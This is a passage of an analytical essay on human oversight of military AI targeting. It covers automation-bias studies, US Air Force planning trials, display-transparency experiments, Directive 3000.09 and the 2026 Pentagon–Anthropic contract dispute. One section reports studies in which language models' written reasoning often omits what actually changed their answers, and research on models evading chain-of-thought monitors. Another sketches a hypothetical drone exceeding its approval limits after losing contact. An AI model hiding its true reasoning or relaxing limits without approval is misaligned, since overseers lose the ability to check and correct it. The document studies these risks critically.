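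Real systems should also be right far more than half the time, and that accuracy can make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system get 500 targets right may well accept its next error more readily than a cadet who first used the adviser ten minutes earlier.

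Paul Lushenko's 2025 study in the US military examined trust with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. Kahn and colleagues cite it, with earlier work on cadets, as evidence that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. The cadets in their own study also gave cautious answers. On balance, they disagreed by 7 percentage points that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed by 27. These answers measure attitudes, and an officer with cautious views can still approve a bad recommendation when tired.

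### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has run trials with working battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. In the DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies get a week or two to build planning tools, and crews in Las Vegas then use the tools in a simulated battle. Most of the official accounts come from Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the host squadron's wing. The table gives the main published results.

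| Trial | Task | Speed | Number of options | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on a par with human ones |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | 10 plans, against 3 | About 70% valid for one tool |
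| September 2025 | Draw up courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Not published | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | Not published | Not published |

According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews in the April trial worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. A fairer design would have had half the crews use the tools first.

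The July trial produced the largest claims about speed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced plans 400 times faster than people. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, gave a factor of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Neither figure includes the time needed to check the plans. If an officer spent one minute checking each plan, the software's ten plans would take about ten minutes in total and the crew's three would take 19, so the software's advantage in plans per minute would fall from 400-fold to about sixfold.

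The plans needed checking because, according to Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer working on the programme, they "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that sent an infrared-guided weapon against a target in cloudy weather. An officer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch that error. Claude expected developers to correct such faults given more than two weeks, but thought a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

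AI tools can produce more solutions than an officer has time to check. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 were not, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so an officer would look only at the top few. But a tool that does not account for clouds when it makes a plan may not account for them when it ranks one either, and the Air Force has not said how many of the top-ranked solutions were valid.

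### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

The September result overstates the software's advantage because it compares the best of seven teams' tools with the overall result for people. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those made by American, British and Canadian personnel. The Air Force published only the winning team's score.

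Ohlund himself gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship or investigating a strange electronic signal, and put the crews under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the best software retained but people forgot. The winning company had also reformatted all the data for its tool beforehand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

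The crews' low score is still informative, because war presents people with unfamiliar problems. If people produce a valid plan only 48% of the time in such conditions, they may also be poor at spotting invalid plans when they review the machine's. Checking a plan could be easier than making one, but the trial did not measure this.

The simulation also did not show that developers had fixed the fault with clouds. It could not fully include weather, so organisers added weather by hand as events such as airfield closures and delays.

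First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more, though she described some of their output as "about 80% solutions". Such output makes a good draft if the user can find what is missing. The War Zone describes the opposite reaction in an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, when one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

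The May 2026 trial linked three tools, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to draw up plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia says his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. Linking tools also lets errors accumulate. If each of the three were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley gives no figures for speed, number or usability for the next trial, held in July 2026.

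The DASH trials, the most realistic of these experiments, measure what the software produces and how fast crews work with it. The published results don't include how often crews accepted bad plans or rejected good ones, so there is no figure to compare with the cadets' 8%.

### What is known about training

None of these experiments measures how much any kind of training reduces errors. The gap between 8% and 18% often comes closest. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, and 59% of the cadets were studying science or engineering, compared with 36% of the civilians. Cadets may also have tried harder at a military task.

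The study's model gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Once it separates cadets from civilians, AI background makes no detectable difference to how often people follow wrong advice. That doesn't refute the curve from the nine-country study, because the model tests only for a straight-line effect. But the cadets' average background score was 0.41, almost exactly where the earlier curve peaks. The comparison is loose because the two studies weight the score differently. If it holds, the curve would predict that cadets switch more than most people, but they switched less.

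Knowing the subject matter looks more promising than knowing about AI. In the nine-country study, people who were better at recognising aircraft switched less, and the cadets were much better at it than the civilians. This is also only a correlation, but the mechanism is plain, because a person who can identify an aircraft by its tail and wing tips can check the advice. The finding fits John Hawley's complaint that Patriot crews lacked air-defence expertise as well as knowledge of their system.

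Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. They don't say how large the effect is. The only numerical estimate of an improvement is for a change to software rather than procedure. The Air Force projected that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of its recommendations that were valid in the July 2025 trial from about 70% to more than 90%.

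The Air Force may be aiming to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents rather than better at judging their advice. Its plans depend on that comfort, which will take new doctrine, training and permissions, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026). It is easier to make people comfortable with AI than to teach them to tell good advice from bad. Nguyen's trust grew within a two-week trial, but nobody tested whether she had also become better at judging the plans.

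West Point could measure the effect of its own teaching with little effort. It could randomly assign half of a year's cadets to take the relevant classes before the aircraft test and the other half to take them afterwards, then compare how often each group followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. With 236 cadets, the comparison would probably detect an effect as large as the gap between cadets and civilians, but it might miss a smaller one.

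## Experiments on operators and machines understanding each other

The West Point cadets could reject bad advice because they could identify the aircraft themselves. An officer reviewing a target nomination usually can't go and look at the building, so a good decision depends on what the system shows about how it reached its proposal. The system also needs the commander's intent in a form it can use. Researchers have tested many times how well operators understand these systems, but their work on getting systems to understand commanders consists mostly of designs and proposals.

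### Goal, reasons and forecast

The most widely used model of what a system should show its operator comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information into three levels. The first is the system's goal, current state and proposed action. The second is the reasons for that action, including the constraints the system took into account. The third is the forecast outcome, with the chance of success and the uncertainty. For the workshop in the opening example, the first level would be a proposal to bomb it tonight. The second would be the evidence from the lorries and phone links. The third might be a forecast that the strike would stop repairs for a month, with a warning that nobody knows whether the bus mechanics sleep there.

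A system doesn't always have to show all three. When time is short, the proposed action and the forecast may be enough. The altitude readout on the *Vincennes* showed less than that, giving the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to increase trust. If a system is unreliable, a display that reveals this should make people trust the system less. The useful measures are therefore how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice.

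*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on students who directed unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, a software planner recommended one plan and offered a second. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of detail. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the recommended plan wrong.

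The simplest display showed only the plan. The second added the planner's reasons, in text and in a chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, reports that participants accepted correct advice 87% of the time when they saw reasons, an 11% improvement over the plan alone, and 89% of the time when they also saw uncertainty. Participants were also best at rejecting wrong advice with the third display.

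Trust also rose, but according to Bhaskara only once the display showed uncertainty. Workload and response time did not increase, which surprised researchers because earlier studies had found that extra information slowed people down.

Reasons may have helped because the planner's mistakes came from leaving out information the operator had. If the planner lists speed, coverage and vehicle type as its reasons, an operator who has just read a new order from the commander can see that the order is missing. The same list would be less helpful to a reviewer with no other source of information.

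### When more detail stopped helping

Later experiments found a less consistent benefit. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a near-repeat of the vehicle experiment, in which people again did best with the fullest display but took longer to decide. In another experiment, participants monitored a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot and predicted its behaviour better when it displayed its reasons and forecasts. Also displaying its uncertainty brought no further improvement.

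The most awkward result for targeting comes from a convoy experiment in which a software agent recommended route changes and participants often accepted them without checking. They were less complacent when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it also said that the fog report was an hour old, they were about as complacent as people given no reason, and said they trusted the agent more.

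Participants probably didn't know what to do with the age of the information, so this result isn't necessarily a reason to leave it out. An hour-old fog report might still be accurate or might be useless. Reviewers needed to know the age of the information about Minab, and a target display could make such a date less ambiguous by stating what follows from it, for example that nobody has checked the building's use since 2015 and that the target needs a new image before approval.

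Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that agent transparency had a generally positive but uneven effect. Only two experiments recorded a higher workload. Twelve used participants who were not experts in the task, often students, and the smallest had ten participants.

In one set of experiments, licensed nuclear plant operators responded faster to faults when displays showed what individual automatic components were doing. When an automated agent ran an entire start-up, displays of its activity brought no clear benefit, and the operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Watching the agent may have taken their attention away from the plant. Someone supervising a largely automatic air-defence battery could face the same problem.

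### Explanations of wrong answers

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promised that new learning systems would "explain their rationale" and convey how they would behave in future (quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems*, 2025). The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. In a 2021 retrospective, its managers, David Gunning and colleagues, reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that an explanation improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need it. The effort of interpreting it could also make performance worse. They found explanations most helpful when the AI was wrong.

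Other experiments contradict that last finding. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their combined accuracy.

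The best evidence from military-style tasks supports the same conclusion. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments by the same research group in which students chose between two unmanned vehicles with advice from software. A more detailed display led students to accept correct advice more often, decide faster and trust the software more. It did not help them reject wrong advice more often, and it made them more inclined to agree with the software in general.

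In the group's two newest experiments, the detailed display made the adviser's mistakes visible. If the adviser had missed rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the adviser's chart. People could catch the error by comparing the two, but the extra detail did not make them reject wrong advice more often.

In targeting, a better display can raise reviewers' overall accuracy without reducing the number of wrong targets they approve. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right. With a simple display, reviewers accept 680 of the right recommendations and 80 of the wrong ones. With a detailed display, they accept 720 of the right ones and still accept 80 of the wrong ones. The share of correct decisions, which includes rejecting wrong recommendations, rises from 80% to 84%.

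Letting people ask for detail when they wanted it didn't solve the problem. In the second new experiment, 21 of 88 participants never opened the detailed display and only 12 opened it every time. In the first, participants did not ask for detail more often on missions marked high-risk, even though they stood to lose more of their bonus on them.

A confidence score is a shorter kind of explanation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. Telling participants whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident made no overall difference. They relied on it less when it was less confident, but they rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

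### Reasons written by a language model

The displays in these experiments showed the adviser's actual calculations, whereas a language model generates its written justification as text and may leave out whatever determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint and, when the hint changed the model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

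Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so looking thorough was no sign that an explanation was honest. Both models date from early 2025 and were tested on exam questions rather than target folders, so the percentages are weak evidence about any current military system.

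Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a qualification later that year, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When they made the tasks difficult enough that a model had to work through the steps in writing, the written reasoning did reveal what it was doing. Stated reasons are therefore most doubtful when the model can do the task without writing out the steps.

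Target records contain many shortcuts a model could rely on. For example, it could rate a building as military because of an old database label, then explain the rating with three paragraphs about vehicle movements and the height of the walls. An officer could confirm that every detail in the explanation is true without examining the label that determined the rating.

The officer should therefore treat the justification as a list of claims to check against the original images and reports, not as a record of how the model reached its answer. Staff can also test whether the answer depends on the database label by removing the label and running the request again. If the building drops from ninth on the list to four-hundredth, the label affected its ranking, regardless of the reasons given in the justification. This test takes more computing but doesn't require staff to trust the model's explanation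 of its own reasoning.

### What software stores of a commander's wishes

Software needs the commander's wishes in a form it can calculate with. The easiest form to store is a no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A program can compare a proposed target's coordinates with the list and block a match. This check doesn't protect a clinic that opened last month and isn't on the list, or one listed with the wrong coordinates.

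Rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, are harder to put into code. A ban on firing outside a marked area translates well, but permission to fire at someone who shows hostile intent does not, because no sensor measures intent. Developers have to substitute something measurable, as Patriot's developers did when they defined an attacking missile by its flight path. The Lieber Institute article gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. If its training data left out people with disabilities, the software could mark a civilian with an unusual gait as a danger.

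Systems often represent priorities as numerical weights. In the Tatasciore experiments, a mission might give 80% of the weight to one factor, such as travel time, and 10% each to fuel and the risk of discovery. Weights work for preferences, but they can't guarantee that a prohibition is respected. Suppose a targeting program gives military value 60% of the weight, speed 30% and civilian safety 10%. A target that scores 100 on military value and speed but zero on civilian safety gets a total of 90, and ranks above one that scores 80 on all three. If the commander would never accept the first target, the program has to treat civilian safety as a limit that no other score can offset.

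Even a correct limit can stop serving its purpose. A commander who wants to protect patients might forbid strikes within 500 metres of a hospital. If the staff then move the patients to a school two kilometres away, the software still protects the empty hospital but not the school. A human subordinate who knew the reason for the rule would probably ask about the school. The Australian military's definition of commander's intent includes the purpose of an operation as well as its method and end state, but a fixed rule leaves out the purpose.

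Designers have also tried to build systems that track the operator. The supply robot's display showed the robot's estimate of what the squad was doing, so that soldiers could notice if it was wrong. Bhaskara describes a model by Joseph Lyons in which a system would detect that its operator was tired or overloaded, then raise an alert, recommend more automation or take control. Such a shift to automation may be sensible for keeping an aircraft level, but in a weapon it would move decisions to the software when the operator was least able to check them.

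Nobody has a good measure of how well operators and machines understand each other. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Meaningful Human Command* that studies of shared understanding question only the human, and that the machine's half is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

### An order, a fallen tree and a lost link

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein and colleagues describe what joint work requires. Partners must agree to work together, be able to predict each other's actions (mutual predictability), and be able to redirect each other (directability). They also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions that they keep repairing as things change.

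Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional mission to show how these conditions depend on one another. A soldier is badly wounded, and anti-aircraft weapons rule out evacuation by helicopter, so the commander decides to send the soldier to a field hospital in an unmanned ground vehicle.

| Stage | What happens between commander and vehicle | Condition involved |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The vehicle offers a fast exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow hidden one. The commander picks the second and puts concealment above speed. | Common ground |
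| Order | The commander wants a report if the risk of detection rises, and a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle repeats the main points back. | Common ground, predictability |
| Dust on the track | The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, adding 2–3%, and reports it. The commander agrees. | Predictability |
| Fallen tree | The only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through. | Directability fails |
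| No contact | The vehicle takes the detour. The commander's approval arrives when it is already partway round. | Only earlier common ground remains |

The vehicle was probably right to take the detour. On an hour's journey, 5% is three minutes and 7% is just over four, and waiting by the tree could have delayed the soldier by more than that. But the order, which required the vehicle to send a recommendation before a detour of more than 5%, didn't specify whether to wait for an answer or what to do if none came. The paper first presents the 5% as a point at which to report and later as a limit that the vehicle exceeded.

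A human driver would fill that gap from experience of wounded soldiers and of this commander, but for software somebody has to fill it in advance. One more sentence in the order, telling the vehicle to take the shortest covered detour if it lost contact, would have filled the gap. The read-back could have prompted that sentence by including what the vehicle would do without a link.

### Handling a machine like a trained dog

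In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that armed forces should treat the operators of opaque AI like animal handlers. People work safely with animals whose minds they can't inspect, and a dog handler knows from long experience when a dog is likely to misbehave. Operators would take part in the AI system's training, see its mistakes, try to trick it into making more, go with it on operations and help investigate its failures. In the field, they would be responsible for deciding when not to use it.

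Wood doubts that explanations can replace this experience. People have to trust an explanation before it helps them, and a system that explains itself badly may deserve less trust than one that offers no explanation. The experiments give this some support. The proposal would also correct a weakness in Patriot training, which gave crews little practice with the system's errors.

Wood acknowledges several limits to the comparison with dogs. One fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once. Software doesn't fail from fear or excitement, so a handler must learn other warning signs, such as jamming or unfamiliar surroundings. Attachment to a machine can also put soldiers in danger. One ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program that the army can load into replaceable vehicles, so that the handler keeps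 the same partner when a vehicle is lost.

Wood pays too little attention to two further problems. First, an update can change a program's behaviour overnight, while a dog behaves much the same from week to week, so handlers would need to retrain after each significant update. Second, people develop a feel for a system only if they find out when it was wrong. A dog's handler sees the mistake at once, but analysts who approved Lavender's junior suspects as targets often never learned who had died. More experience of that kind would have made them more confident without improving their judgement.

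The idea fits a small team with one type of drone better than it fits Maven, whose 50,000 users can't all help to train it. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and reports no trial of it. A trial would need to compare how often handlers and ordinary operators decline to use a system that is about to fail.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative to meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They argue that such control suits war badly because it needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and gives up much of the speed for which armies buy autonomous systems. Meaningful human command is based on how Western armies already direct people. A commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and a subordinate decides how to carry out the task.

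Kate Devitt introduced the advance control directive in 2023. It is modeled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would approve a limited set of actions in advance for a range of situations. The advantage over a rushed approval is that staff and lawyers have time to examine the directive, and investigators can later compare it with what the machine did.

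It also depends on the commander foreseeing the situation. For situations the commander hasn't foreseen, Hepworth and colleagues rely on "disciplined initiative", in which the machine departs from its instructions when the commander's purpose requires it. The military analyst Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" to whether machines could follow a commander's intent or show such initiative. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes to both, citing advances in AI and their story of the ground vehicle, though they keep initiative within set bounds. The story illustrates what they mean, but because they wrote it themselves, it can't be evidence that a real vehicle would make equally good choices.

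The example is also an easy case, because the vehicle's task was to save a life and the worst likely result of its initiative was a short delay. An armed drone might have orders to consult its operator before attacking anything outside a marked area. If it lost contact and relaxed that limit to serve the wider mission, as the vehicle relaxed its 5%, it would carry out an attack that nobody had approved, and the operator could agree to it only afterwards. The directive for a weapon therefore has to separate the limits the machine may adjust from those it may never cross, and the machine should have fewer permissions after losing contact than before.

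## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the Anthropic dispute

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. A weapon that can't keep within its commander's limits must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator, so a drone in that position without a radio link would have to break off. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, partly because Anthropic insisted on a stricter limit in its contracts.

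### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". A US government paper from 2018 called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can consist of deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without anyone having to approve each attack.

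The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone that a pilot has locked onto a truck is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it then loses contact with the pilot, while one that searches a district for any truck of that type is autonomous.

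Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the intended time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The table shows which weapons need review, with invented examples.

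| Weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Drone locked onto a truck its pilot chose | No |
| Supervised defence of crewed vehicles or staffed bases against urgent or mass attacks, aimed only at equipment | Battery that shoots down missiles unless its crew stops it | No |
| The same kind of defence for uncrewed vehicles | Gun protecting a robot ship | No |
| Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | Jammer that disables drones | No |
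| Any other autonomous weapon | Drone that hunts for rocket launchers | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need |

The second row seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode, despite the accidents of 2003. A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and make clear whether the person or the system performs each action. The armed services must certify that operators have had training that covers what the system can and can't do.

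These rules address real failures. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" while the batteries were in automatic mode needed this kind of display. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims, and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

The directive was also not written for advisory software. The 2023 version excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", an exclusion not listed in the 2012 version (Department of Defense, 2012). The directive covers software built into a weapon to point out or rank targets, but appears not to cover a separate platform such as Maven. Its requirements for clear displays and trained operators therefore didn't apply to the screens on which staff reviewed the Minab school.

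ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) quotes an official who described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the first version, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's gun aimed at incoming missiles needs different supervision from a drone over a town. But without criteria for either case, outsiders can't tell whether a particular weapon meets the standard.

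British policy has used a similar phrase. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could be live supervision or limits set in advance, so Britain did not require a person to approve each attack either.

### A policy the Pentagon can change

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it. Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, to report every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of any waiver of a review, though the public might not find out.

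The 2023 definitions were still in use in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they needed an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition may soon matter for more weapons. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners had deadlines for it by early December.

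### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it later became part of Maven. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the dispute, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

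In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the military's expertise. He defended the surveillance limit on the grounds that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

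In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or might use an emergency production law to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

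Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth wrote that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

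Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum: Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and its leaders had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that last operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, based on press reports in the court record.

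Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. His account is the best evidence for the Pentagon's complaint, because a commander under attack can't depend on a company answering the phone. But the calls he described concerned exceptions to a ban, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation in question. Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice of the label.

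### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They disagreed.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered by the law | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: label unlawful | 25 September 2026: label lawful, by two votes to one |
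| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic's motives don't matter, only what it could do to Claude |

The California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose sweeping penalties on a critic. She also rejected the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into Claude. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use.

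The appeals court accepted that there was no switch to turn Claude off. But Anthropic trains each new version, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the military can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Katsas found it reasonable to fear that the company might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic could not sabotage an operation under way but could train the next version to refuse certain tasks. Testing might reveal such a change, but the Pentagon would then have only an old model or none.

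Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position. He argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

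The Pentagon's case rested partly on the unpredictability of Anthropic's model, a point Anthropic had made itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying in May that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than similar AI models. A replacement would therefore be unpredictable too, which is a reason for caution about letting any such model select targets.

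On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the surviving label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' military work.

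Hegseth argued that the government should decide whether an AI model is fit to control a weapon. He did not claim in his public statement that Claude was ready to do so, and neither court had to decide the question. His argument is strong in a democracy, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The argument for the contract term is that a promise to a supplier would still bind the Pentagon if it waived its own directive. "All lawful uses" would also have included any autonomous weapon that passed the senior review or that officials had exempted from it.

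### When a human veto helps and when it harms

Anthropic's claim about reliability is part of an older disagreement. People who favour more autonomy argue that once a machine is accurate enough, a human veto causes deaths. The person with the veto may refuse a correct shot at an incoming missile, or decide so slowly that an opponent without this check fires first. People also introduce mistakes, as the *Vincennes* crew did when they misreported an altitude that their computers had recorded correctly.

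Their opponents reply that accuracy in tests does not carry over to war, where the weather changes and the enemy tries to deceive the machine. A weapon that makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.3%, or 30 wrong attacks in 10,000, even if the war resembles the test. They see a veto as a safeguard against rare but very large errors, such as an attack on a crowded school.

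The veto's usefulness depends largely on whether the person and the machine make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a machine picks out 1,000 objects, of which 950 are real targets and 50 are not. A reviewer checks them all and wrongly refuses 2% of the real targets, or 19. With separate evidence, such as live video when the machine used radar, the reviewer might catch 40 of the 50 errors. If both rely on the same blurred image or old database, the reviewer might catch only five.

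| | No check | Reviewer with separate evidence | Reviewer with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objects attacked | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Real targets refused | 0 | 19 | 19 |
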